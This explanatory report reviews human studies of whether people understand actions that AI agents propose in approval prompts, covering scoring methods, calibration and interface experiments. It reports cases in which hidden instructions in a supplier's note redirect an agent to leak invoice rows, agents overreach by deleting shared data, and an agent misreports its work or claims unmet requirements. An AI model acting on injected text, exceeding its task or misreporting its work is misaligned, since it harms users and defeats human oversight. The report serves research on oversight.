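# How human studies measure whether people understand the actions an AI agent proposes

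## What does it mean to understand an action that an agent proposes?

An AI agent uses a large language model to take actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file, rather than only write replies. Many agents ask a person for approval before taking an action with outside consequences. How much this protects anyone depends on whether the person can tell what the action will do. Researchers in human–computer interaction and computer security test this by showing people proposed actions, some of them harmful, and recording what they say about the actions and which ones they stop. Much of the method comes from older work on phone permissions and security warnings, where researchers faced the same main difficulty. They can easily measure something close to understanding and report it as understanding.

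### Agents, tool calls and approval prompts

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a system that combines a language model with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. A tool is a function that another program offers to the model, such as searching an inbox, moving a file or booking a room. Under the Model Context Protocol, a published specification for connecting models to such programs, each tool has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. A tool call is one use of a tool with the inputs filled in. The model chooses the tool and writes the inputs, and ordinary software then executes the call.

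An approval prompt is a message in which an agent shows a proposed action and asks a person to allow or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that 15 of the 21 production agent systems it examined used approval prompts as of April 2026. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this default.

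Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder on a shared drive. The agent lists the contents, moves some files, and then proposes to delete a subfolder called "Old drafts", which five colleagues also use. The prompt shows the subfolder's name, the word "delete" and two buttons.

The prompt is accurate, but the user cannot learn from it that five other people open the folder, whether the drive keeps deleted folders for a while, or what the agent moved into "Old drafts" a few minutes earlier. Anthropic describes a similar case, adapted from its own incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.

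*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information in a prompt into four kinds: the exact inputs of the call, the limits the user set at the start, the history of earlier steps, and the combined consequence. The conventional prompt in the experiment, a short description of the action, had none of these. An application that follows the Model Context Protocol should at least show the inputs. It cannot supply the other three by repeating a supplier's notes on how its tool behaves, because the specification requires applications to treat those notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

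### The parts of comprehension

Understanding a proposed action means being able to say correctly what it will change, for whom, and whether anyone can undo it. This often requires knowing the steps that came before it.

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) gives a much longer list. In four workshops, 12 specialists in language models, interfaces and AI safety revised a draft classification of what happens when an agent operates an app. The final version has ten broad categories and 35 narrower ones. The team built it to label actions and test language models, so it doesn't show which of the ten categories a person needs to decide well, but it does include all the parts of comprehension that matter most for an approval.

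*What changes.* Deleting "Old drafts" removes the files from the shared drive, not only from the user's own view of it. People often understand only part of what an action changes. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 308 owners of Android phones about the permission lists then shown before an app was installed. For the permission to place phone calls, 30 respondents correctly chose "place phone calls", and 27 chose "charge purchases to your credit card". The researchers suspect that many people answered from the large heading above the permission, which was about services that cost money. Across all questions, 21% of answers were completely correct, while 53% contained at least one correct choice. Measured understanding therefore depends a good deal on how strictly researchers mark the answers.

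*Who is affected.* The first draft by Zhang and colleagues had a heading for effects on the user but none for effects on other people, which was added through the workshops. If researchers listing consequences can overlook other people, so can a user tidying a drive. In the "Old drafts" case, the whole problem is the effect on the user's colleagues.

Understanding an action includes knowing *whether anyone can undo it*. The same workshops rejected a simple three-step scale of reversibility. Some messaging apps let a sender retract a message for only two minutes. A customer can easily cancel an order before it ships, but has to return the goods afterwards. Reverting an edit in a shared document restores the text, but the edit stays in the history. A good answer about "Old drafts" might be "yes, for thirty days, if the administrator does it", and even then a colleague may have lost an afternoon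 looking for a file.

To understand a proposed action, a person may need to know what the agent did earlier. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Midway, instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Nothing is wrong with the tool, the recipient or the file name. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a person can recognise only by connecting the proposal with an earlier event. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself. "Old drafts" would become a cumulative case if the agent had just moved a colleague's current work into it.

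### Reading, confidence, trust, wanting and clicking

Five other things are easier to record than comprehension, and studies often measure them in its place.

Reading the prompt is necessary for understanding it, but people who read it still understand little. In Felt and colleagues' Android survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. This group got 30.3% of the comprehension questions right, compared with 18.6% for everyone else.

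People can become more confident without understanding more. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether answers from a web-browsing agent were correct. Participants used a standard display for some tasks and a new one, which listed the task's requirements with check marks, for others. Accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much in a group of 12. But when people wrongly accepted a bad answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.6 with the standard display and 4.8 with the new one. The sample is tiny, the confidence interval for that difference only just excludes zero, and participants judged finished answers rather than pending actions. Even so, a researcher who had measured only confidence would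 have recorded an improvement.

Trust is a belief about the agent, and a person can hold it without knowing anything about the action. In an earlier study by the same team, a participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Some trust is reasonable when an agent is nearly always right. But a user who allows the deletion of "Old drafts" only because they trust the agent could not say who is about to lose access to it.

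Whether people approve an action depends on whether they want it as well as whether they understand it. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be right, but someone can also understand a plan perfectly and reject it because they would rather do the job another way.

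The last substitute for understanding is clicking the right button. Suppose four users each get the "Old drafts" prompt. One refuses because she knows her colleagues work in the folder. Another refuses anything with the word "delete" in it. The third allows the deletion, wrongly thinking the folder is a private copy. The fourth allows it after agreeing with all five colleagues last week to retire the folder. The first and fourth users understood what they were deciding, but their clicks don't distinguish them from the other two. To identify them, a researcher has to ask, for instance by having people predict the outcome before they see it.

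### Four possible results

Another problem is that "allow" was the right answer for the user who had cleared the deletion with her colleagues. Researchers score a participant's answer against a ground truth, which is the outcome or the correct decision. In the plain version of the example, nobody has asked the colleagues, so the ground truth is that the deletion does harm and the user should refuse it. The deletion is also an overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the user gave, whether or not it does harm.

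Establishing the ground truth can be hard. Wang and colleagues point out that whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on the user's files and way of working. An experimenter has to invent both. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants changed their minds partway through about what would count as a correct result. The answer key can also be wrong. Felt and colleagues discovered only later that any Android app could already view and edit the photo library without permission, which changed the correct answer to their question about the camera.

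With the ground truth settled, every decision falls into one of four cells.

| | The person allows it | The person refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful or unauthorised action** | Miss: five colleagues lose "Old drafts" | Catch: the folder stays |
| **Harmless, authorised action** | Correct approval: the agent removes an empty folder that only the user had | False refusal: the empty folder stays and the user has to deal with it |

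The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that people refuse. In experiments, researchers usually plant these actions among ordinary ones. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless, authorised actions that people refuse. Neither rate means much alone, since a person who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but gets no use from the agent. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the conventional prompt refused 54 of 120 harmful proposals and 10 of 120 harmless ones, a catch rate of 45% and a false refusal rate of 8%. Both rates were higher, at 76% and 14%, among people with a redesigned prompt that stated the combined consequence and linked it to the evidence. To separate better judgement from a greater readiness to refuse, researchers compute discrimination, which is how well a person tells harmful from harmless actions, and criterion, which is how much suspicion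 the person needs before refusing.

The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are harmful. It was one half in that experiment, and the researchers warn that people who rarely encounter violations may behave differently.

That warning is about ecological validity, which is how well a study's result holds in the everyday setting the study represents. The base rate is only one threat to it. Participants who checked the web-browsing agent's answers had a browser and about five minutes per task, and many redid the task themselves. Several told Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues that they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

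### Why approval without understanding protects little

A person whose answers don't depend on what the proposed actions do will refuse harmful and harmless ones equally often. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a user refuses 3% of the proposals without understanding them. Of the roughly 30 proposals refused, an average of 0.3 will be harmful, so the user will typically approve more than nine of the ten harmful actions. The approvals may even make things worse if they lead everyone to believe that somebody checked; Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write of "an illusion of accountability".

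Real users do better than chance, though perhaps not by much. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic published the figure to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. The study recorded only clicks, so its data don't separate testers who didn't read the command from those who misread it or assumed that nothing in a test could do damage. The result is good evidence that having a prompt is not enough, but much weaker evidence that the problem is a lack of comprehension.

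The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is more useful here because it scored comprehension separately from decisions. Across four interfaces that gave people progressively more help, comprehension rose from 57% to 68%, 77% and 82%, and the catch rate rose from 45% to 57%, 68% and 76%. This is an association between averages, with 20 unpaid volunteers per interface, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. The result is consistent with people refusing harmful actions because they understand them. But the richer displays may instead have made everyone slower and warier, and false refusals did go up a little.

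A person can also catch some harmful actions with a rule of thumb. A user who refuses any action with "delete" in it would prevent the deletion of "Old drafts" without knowing that anyone else uses it. But he would also refuse many harmless deletions, and he would let the invoice file go to the auditor because that action deletes nothing.

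## How can a study test whether someone foresees an action's outcome?

A prediction task tests foresight directly by asking participants to state an action's outcome before they see it. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) gave 119 students such a task, using a video game about landing a spacecraft. The students first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched recordings of other landings, some flown by a trained neural network and some by a human. Each recording stopped between half and three quarters of the way through, and the students guessed whether the craft would land safely. They received no feedback, and a correct guess on either of two randomly chosen recordings earned them eight Swiss francs.

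Students who knew which pilot they were watching foresaw 66% of the human's failed landings but only 54% of the network's, where random guessing would give 50%. Afterwards, they estimated that they had guessed right about equally often for both pilots, so they hadn't noticed that the network was harder to predict.

A landing either succeeds or fails, so people's guesses about it are easy to score. Deleting a shared folder has several consequences, and the score depends a good deal on how researchers ask about them.

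### Five ways to ask

Researchers could write a version of the "Old drafts" case with fixed facts. In it, five colleagues use the folder, and the participant can open a panel that lists them. According to the drive's help page, only an administrator can restore a deleted folder, and only within thirty days of its deletion.

The simplest item is an open question, such as "What will happen if you press Allow?" The participant types an answer, and a marker gives one point for each consequence it correctly identifies. If the agent proposes deleting a shared folder, the consequences are that the files leave the shared drive, that colleagues lose them too, and that an administrator can restore them within thirty days. This format shows what participants think of without help, which is probably close to what a user has in mind at a real prompt. Guessing adds little to scores, since few people will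 guess "thirty days" by luck. Scores tend instead to understate what people know, because someone who writes "it deletes the folder" may know that colleagues use it but not think that worth typing. A researcher can follow up with "Will this affect anyone else?", but that question gives a participant who had forgotten the colleagues a good reason to say yes, so the open answer and the follow-up need separate marks.

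Multiple choice is quicker to mark and much easier to guess. A first attempt might look like this:

> The agent deletes "Old drafts". Which of these will be true an hour later?
>
> (a) The folder is gone from your view, but colleagues can still open it.
>
> (b) The folder is gone for everyone, and you can restore it yourself.
>
> (c) The folder is gone for everyone, and only an administrator can restore it.
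>
> (d) The folder is gone for everyone, and nobody can restore it.

The wrong options are plausible, as they should be, and each matches a particular misunderstanding. But in three of the four options, the folder disappears for everyone, so an alert participant can work out that part of the answer from the pattern. Asking separately who loses the folder and who can restore it would avoid this hint.

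Researchers can correct a score for guessing by assuming that a share *k* of participants know the answer and everyone else guesses evenly among *m* options. The share who answer correctly is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. If 55% choose the right one of four options, *k* is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 40%. But guesses may not be even, because people who can rule out two implausible options have a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly, and people who don't know the answer may all favor the same option.

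Felt and colleagues used a stricter form of multiple choice in their survey of Android users. Each respondent got three questions drawn at random from eleven. Each question listed four statements about what a permission allowed, and respondents could tick any combination. One statement was completely wrong, and another tested a fine distinction, such as between reading a calendar and adding events to it. They gave credit only for the exact combination. Four statements allow 16 combinations, so random ticking would get a question right about once in 16 tries. Only 8 of the 302 respondents who answered all three questions got all three right.

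Strict marking can also distort results. Two of the eleven questions concerned the same permission, which lets an app read text messages. In one, the only correct statement was that the app could read messages the user had received, and 31% of respondents got it right. The other listed messages sent and messages received as separate correct statements. About half of its 54 respondents ticked each, but none ticked exactly those two. It's hard to believe that they understood the permission so much less than the people given the other question.

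A third format replaces sentences with a picture of the drive. Participants see 20 things that could change, including folders, files and the people who can open them, and mark whatever will be different after the deletion. Suppose eight of them will change: the folder "Old drafts", the two files inside it, and the access of five colleagues. A participant marks the folder and its two files, but also wrongly marks a neighbouring folder. If researchers count every item, this participant scores 14 out of 20, because they correctly left 11 things unmarked. But someone who marks nothing would score 12. A better measure divides the number of correct marks by the number of items that the participant marked or that appear in the answer key. This participant then scores 3 out of 9, and someone who marks nothing scores zero. Marking a picture is a good way to find out how far people think an action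 reaches, but the picture can also give them hints, because seeing colleagues' names suggests that colleagues might be affected.

"What if" questions change one fact and ask for the prediction again, to test whether a participant knows which facts the outcome depends on. If an agent proposes deleting a folder, a study might ask, "Suppose only you had access to this folder. Would anyone else lose files?" or "Suppose the agent had moved a colleague's current report into it five minutes ago. Would the deletion remove work that somebody needs?" Giving credit only when someone answers both the original question and the variant correctly cuts the success rate of random yes-or-no guessing from a half to a quarter. People reasonably assume that a fact matters if a researcher mentions it, so some variants should change a detail that doesn't affect the outcome, such as "Suppose the button read 'Clean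 up' and did exactly the same thing." A user who refuses anything containing the word "delete" would probably change his answer to that variant.

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, systematically varied smart-home rules that make a device or online service do something when a condition occurs. They combined four triggers, such as "the doorbell rings" and "it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm", with three actions, and asked online participants when each action would end. For example, if a rule turns the lights on between 3:00 and 4:00 pm, a participant has to decide whether they go off at 4:00. Because the same triggers and actions recurred across questions, the researchers could trace differences in the answers to the type of trigger or action. Non-programmers often confuse momentary events with other kinds of trigger, and Andrao, Treccani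 and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, investigated which linguistic clues help them. A test item that swaps "if" for "when" may therefore reveal part of the answer.

In the remaining format, participants explain the action back, in response to a prompt such as "Tell a friend what the agent is about to do and why it might matter." Felt and colleagues did this in person with 25 Android users, who read aloud the permissions of an app on their own phone and explained them. Interviewers asked what a permission meant, why the app had it and whether the app needed it, so each participant had three chances to show understanding. Answers were graded as correct, incomplete, too broad or wrong. On average, 39% of a person's explanations were correct, with individual scores from 0% to 83%. A quarter of the time, participants couldn't describe a permission at all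 after reading it aloud.

Explanations work well for revealing a right answer given for a wrong reason, but people can inflate their score by repeating the words on the screen. An answer such as "It deletes the Old drafts folder" should score zero. Repeating somebody else's explanation is harder to spot, so a study needs a follow-up question that makes the participant use the explanation. One of the 25 users asked the interviewers what the permission to send text messages meant, and repeated their explanation correctly. When the interviewers then asked whether her app could send texts without her knowledge, she wrongly said no. Only 9 of the 25 participants answered that question correctly, which is no better than guessing.

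The answer format can change the apparent result a great deal. For the permission to use the internet, 11% of survey answers were exactly right, while 68% of spoken explanations were correct. For the permission to read contacts, the figures were 13% and zero. Format may not be the only cause, because the two groups were different people and the interviewees were discussing an app they knew. Readers can learn little from a figure such as "comprehension was 11%" unless they also know how it was measured.

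### Where the answer key comes from

For many actions, researchers can find the correct answer by running the action in a sandbox. To test a deletion, for example, they make an isolated copy of the drive with invented users, record its state, carry out the deletion, and list what changed. This works well for a single tool call, because ordinary software executes it and usually does the same thing each time. If the question is about what the agent will do next, one run isn't enough, because the model may act differently the next time. A sandbox can also miss effects outside the copy, such as an automatic email to everyone who shares the folder.

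Running the deletion will show that five accounts lost access to some files. Whether that counts as harm is a judgement, so researchers ask experts to label each action independently. Raw agreement can overstate how consistent the experts are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two experts label 100 actions, each calls 90 of them harmless, and they agree on 90. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. Dropping the actions the experts disagree about makes the test easier than real life.

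Sometimes researchers can only score answers against their own interpretation. Huang and Cakmak set a "logical interpretation" for each kind of trigger and expected most people to share it, but participants disagreed a good deal, and the majority sometimes chose something else. A real device's behaviour would show which answer was right, but in a hypothetical smart home, a "wrong" answer may just be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence.

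Foresight is harder to test when the outcome depends on facts the participant can't see. The ordinary prompt for "Old drafts" doesn't mention the five colleagues. If researchers marked participants wrong for not foreseeing the colleagues' loss, the scores would reflect what the prompt left out as well as what participants understood. Researchers can supply the missing facts, as in the version above, or leave them out and treat "it depends on whether anyone else uses the folder" as the best answer. The second option is often more interesting because it tests whether participants notice what they don't know, which is a large part of deciding well.

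Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran into this problem in another of their studies of the web-browsing agent. Participants could reply that there was "insufficient information to confirm" an answer. The researchers had planned to score replies simply as right or wrong, and realised only as the study ran that "insufficient" was a valid reply for several tasks. Before the analysis, one of them decided which tasks those were. In an earlier study by the team, participants had to compare the cost of aquarium tickets with that of annual passes, but ticket prices changed from day to day. The three participants who noticed differed on whether to use the average, highest or weekend price, so no single answer key could fit all three.

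If the budget allows, it makes sense to score each prediction twice, once against what happened in the sandbox and once against what the participant could have worked out from the screen. If participants score badly only against the sandbox outcome, the prompt didn't give them the information they needed to predict it.

### Asking before the decision or after it

Asking participants about an action's outcome before they decide whether to allow it can change their decision. If a study asks "Who else uses this folder?" and then shows the Allow button, a participant who would have clicked straight through is now thinking about colleagues. The answer may measure comprehension accurately, but the click no longer shows how the participant would respond to a real prompt, which wouldn't come with a question. Asking after the click leaves the decision alone, but the participant may have forgotten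 what the prompt contained, or may make up a reason that fits the choice.

Felt and colleagues suspected a problem of this kind in their own survey. Respondents took the quiz about permissions before being asked whether they had ever decided against an app because of its permissions. About 57% said they had. In the face-to-face interviews, where people had to back up the claim with details, only 20% could. The researchers thought the preceding quiz may have contributed to the gap, along with other possible causes such as the different samples and a general tendency to pick the first option in a list.

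Their interviewers took care to avoid prompting people. They introduced themselves as computer science students and posted the advertisement under the name of a colleague with no publications that participants could look up. They asked people to install an app for shopping coupons, and didn't mention permissions unless the participant did. They waited until the participant had passed the page listing the permissions before asking what had been on it. Of 24 participants, four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew they were there, and ten didn't know that the page listed any. A surprise question like this works only once per person, because afterwards participants know what to look out for.

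Huang and Cakmak asked their most leading questions last, such as whether to allow a rule that needs two events to happen at exactly the same moment. This order kept the leading questions from influencing earlier answers, but they could still influence the answers that followed.

Rationalisation is hard to rule out even when a study asks its questions in a sensible order. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether an answer was correct and then "Why or why not?" People who had accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. That may be why they accepted it, or they may have accepted it because the answer looked fine and then used the process to justify their choice.

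A study can measure how its own questions affect decisions by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first group only decides, the second predicts the outcome and then decides, and the third decides and then answers the comprehension questions. If 20% of the first group refuse the deletion, compared with 35% of the second, asking for a prediction has raised refusals by about 15 percentage points. The first group's decisions are then the ones to compare with everyday use. Researchers also have to choose whether the third group can still see the prompt while answering. People who can see it may work out something they hadn't considered when they clicked, but without it the questions become a memory test.

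### Endsley's freeze-and-ask method

Aviation researchers faced the same difficulty. Quizzing a pilot during a manoeuvre disturbs it, and afterwards the pilot knows how it ended. In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the closest established method for the problem of approvals. Pilots fly a simulator, and researchers freeze it at moments the pilots can't anticipate. The researchers blank the displays, ask questions about the current situation, and compare the answers with the simulator's records.

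Endsley distinguished three levels of awareness. Perception is noticing what is there, comprehension is understanding what it means for the task, and projection is foreseeing what will happen next. If an agent proposes deleting the "Old drafts" folder, a perception question would be "Which folder does the agent want to delete?" A comprehension question would be "Is anyone else using it?" (Endsley's sense of comprehension is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report.) A projection question would be "What will your colleagues find when they open the drive tomorrow?" Someone can easily answer the perception question correctly and get the projection question wrong.

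Two features of SAGAT address the order problem. Participants answer the questions before the outcome, so they can't adjust their answers to fit it. The questions also cover many aspects of the situation and come at unpredictable times, so participants can't learn from any single question what to watch. Endsley found in her own simulator tests that the interruptions did not measurably affect pilots' performance.

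SAGAT needs some adapting for approval prompts. A pilot has to remember a changing situation, but a user can reread a prompt, so blanking the screen may penalise users for forgetting a folder name they had no reason to memorise. A later alternative to SAGAT keeps the displays visible and records how long people take to answer. Approvals are also brief. A pilot might fly for many minutes between freezes, but a user who has just answered six questions about one deletion will read the next prompt differently. It is probably safest to freeze on only a few randomly chosen prompts and to exclude the decisions that follow a freeze from the main analysis.

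The spacecraft experiment by Kandul and colleagues resembles a SAGAT test with only projection questions. Students made a prediction after an interruption, and an unambiguous outcome was recorded. However, they only watched and could not stop a landing.

### Predicting what a rule will allow

Users approve rules as well as single actions. Someone who clicks "always allow" for deletions in a folder has to foresee what the agent might later do under that permission, including in situations nobody has mentioned. Two studies from outside the research on agents suggest people find this hard, particularly when the rule is flawed.

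Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten kinds of bug in if-then rules for connected devices. The bugs involved the order of events, timing, and users' mistaken expectations. The researchers showed 153 online participants a series of ready-made rules, half of which had a bug, and asked them to predict what each rule would do. Most of the ten kinds of bug made correct predictions harder.

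People predict best when a rule does what they would expect anyway, so a study that tests only actions that go as expected will overstate how much they understand. To find out whether someone can foresee trouble, researchers have to include actions that cause it, which is one reason to plant harmful actions among harmless ones.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, set a more demanding test using formal specifications, which are rules written in mathematical logic that limit what a robot may do and when. Engineers often describe such rules as easy to interpret. The researchers found 25 papers that made this kind of claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than its authors.

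In one study, 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, judged specifications for plans in a grid-based game of capture the flag. After instruction and practice questions with feedback, each participant saw 30 game positions, each with a specification for the blue team's plans, and decided whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans in which blue loses. They received $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

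Participants got 45% right on average. This was better than the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three answers, but worse than the roughly 50% expected from ignoring the game and answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications were valid. A correction that assumes even guessing can therefore be misleading.

The participants did lean towards "valid", choosing it more often than "invalid" both for valid specifications and for those that allowed blue to lose. In an approval task, the same leaning would lead people to approve harmful actions. Familiarity with formal methods helped modestly (a rank correlation of 0.28 with the score). Presenting the rules as indented English text or as a decision tree did not significantly improve on the raw formula. A study of this size could have missed a small benefit, but plain English evidently didn't solve the problem, since working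 out everything that a set of constraints permits is difficult in any notation.

### How sure people are, and whether they should be

A wrong prediction does more damage when the person feels certain of it, since a user with doubts may open the sharing panel or ask a colleague. Many studies therefore ask participants to rate their confidence after each answer. Siu and colleagues used a five-point scale and found that people were slightly more confident when they were right than when wrong. The difference was statistically detectable but too small to be useful in practice. Participants who knew formal methods were especially likely to be overconfident.

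Ratings such as "somewhat confident" are harder to check than probabilities, because nobody has defined how often a somewhat confident person should be right. A participant is well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the statements turn out true. For example, if they give 70% to each of a hundred statements, about 70 should turn out true.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures the accuracy of predictions given as probabilities. For each statement, researchers take the probability the participant gave, subtract 1 if the statement turned out true or 0 if false, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the participant was completely certain and wrong every time.

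Here are two participants who predict the outcome of deleting "Old drafts":

| Statement | Outcome | Ana's probability | Ana's squared error | Ben's probability | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The files will leave the shared drive | True | 95% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| At least one colleague will lose access to them | True | 10% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.36 |
| I will be able to restore the folder myself | False | 70% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.36 |
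| The folder above it will disappear too | False | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.33** | | **0.20** |

If a probability above 50% counts as "yes", Ana and Ben gave identical answers and got two out of four right. But Ana was nearly sure that no colleague would be affected, and her confident mistakes gave her a much worse Brier score. She would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% to every question.

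People also get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose Ana believes a statement is 70% likely to be true. If she reports 70%, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she reports 100%, it rises to 0.30. Researchers can therefore pay people according to their Brier score without giving them a reason to exaggerate.

Four statements are too few to judge anyone's calibration, which takes dozens of predictions per person or a large group. A good Brier score also doesn't always reflect understanding. If only one statement in ten is true, someone who answers 10% to all of them scores 0.09 without reading any. Researchers therefore need to compare participants' scores with that baseline as well as with a perfect score of zero. Kandul and colleagues used a simpler check. They asked students to estimate how many of their predictions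 were correct and paid a small bonus to those who came within one of the true number. This reveals overconfidence in general but doesn't identify which predictions people should have doubted.

The work of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues is also most informative about confidence, although their participants judged finished answers. Someone checking a finished answer can, for example, look up a museum's ticket price on its website, but someone asked to approve a deletion can't check its consequences because they haven't happened yet.

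The team first tested three ways of summarising an agent's work with 12 people. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The team then built the list, linked to screenshots and highlighted text, into the check-mark interface that they tested against the standard display.

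With the new interface, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271. That reduction would be useful if real, but the confidence interval for the effect includes zero. Each of the 12 participants judged four answers with each interface, so the small rise in accuracy is only two more correct judgements out of 48.

With the standard display, people rated their confidence 1.4 points higher on average when they rightly accepted an answer than when they wrongly accepted one, so a low rating was some warning of a mistake. With the new interface, the two averages were almost the same. This makes the rise in confidence in wrongly accepted answers more worrying, because users' confidence in this sample no longer indicated whether an accepted answer was right. The green check marks beside the task's requirements may be part of the reason. The researchers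 added them by hand but followed the agent's own reasoning, so participants also saw check marks beside requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

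## Does an approval or a refusal show whether the person understood?

An approval or a refusal does not by itself show whether the person foresaw the harm an action would cause. As the example of the four imagined users of the "Old drafts" prompt showed, someone can refuse a harmful action without foreseeing the harm, or foresee it and still approve. Relying on the decision alone would let researchers skip prediction questions, which can change the decision that follows, but the decision may be either weak or strong evidence of understanding.

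A refusal is evidence of understanding only to the extent that people who understand an action refuse it more often than people who don't. Suppose 50 of 100 users understand that deleting "Old drafts" would take files away from colleagues, and 45 of them refuse. If 15 of the other 50 also refuse, out of general caution, then 45 of the 60 refusals (75%) come from people who understood. But if 35 of the other 50 refuse, the share drops to 45 of 80 (56%). A researcher who already knew that 50% of the users understood would then learn very little from a refusal.

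Approvals have a similar weakness, because people who understand what will happen may want it anyway. Suppose 15 of the 50 people who don't understand refuse and the other 35 approve. If only five of the 50 people who understand approve, an approval looks like good evidence of misunderstanding. But if 30 of them approve because they want the folder gone, an approval is almost no evidence either way.

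A person may also fully understand an action but not know whether the user authorised it. This is probably a bigger problem in experiments than in everyday use, because participants often work from a researcher's instructions and can forget them or misjudge what the instructions allow.

### Decisions and comprehension side by side

Researchers can check whether a decision shows understanding only if they measure comprehension separately, as Hossain and colleagues did. Their experiment compared four interfaces, including their redesigned prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. After two practice trials, each participant made 12 decisions about an agent's proposals in email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Half of the proposals were harmful, and some came at the end of a 12-step workflow.

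| Interface | What it displayed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs | The description and the inputs of the tool call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The inputs, the user's original restrictions and all earlier steps in order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
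| Ledger | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined consequence stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the fall in harmful approvals came from giving people more information. The log and the Ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether organising those facts around the consequence also helps. After allowing for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the share of harmful actions people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the log. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies between 19.7 points lower and 3.8 points higher (the 95% credible interval). They estimated that comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the Ledger, with an interval from 4.1 points lower to 14.8 points higher. The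 Ledger may well be better than the log, but 20 people per interface are too few to show it.

The researchers didn't preregister their analysis, meaning they didn't publish a plan for it before collecting data, so it's harder to rule out that the comparisons they chose to report looked good by chance. They also don't say whether they assigned people to interfaces at random, and a few unusually careful volunteers in one group could have noticeably changed its averages.

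The paper doesn't describe its comprehension questions, which is the biggest gap in its evidence on whether decisions reveal understanding. If participants were asked where the attached file came from, a correct answer is evidence, separate from their decision, that they understood the action. But if they were asked whether sending the file broke the user's restrictions, the question was nearly the same as the decision, and the two scores would rise together whatever people understood. People with the Ledger could also have copied some answers from its statement of the consequence.

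The totals still give some idea of how often a correct decision can accompany a wrong answer about the action. With the conventional prompt, participants made the right decision 164 times out of 240. If each decision came with one comprehension question, their score of 57.1% corresponds to 137 correct answers, so at least 27 correct decisions came with a wrong answer. With the Ledger, participants made 194 correct decisions and, on the same assumption, gave 196 correct answers. Although those totals are close, as many as 44 of the correct decisions could still have come with a wrong answer. The paper reports only averages, so readers can't match each decision to its comprehension answer to find the actual number.

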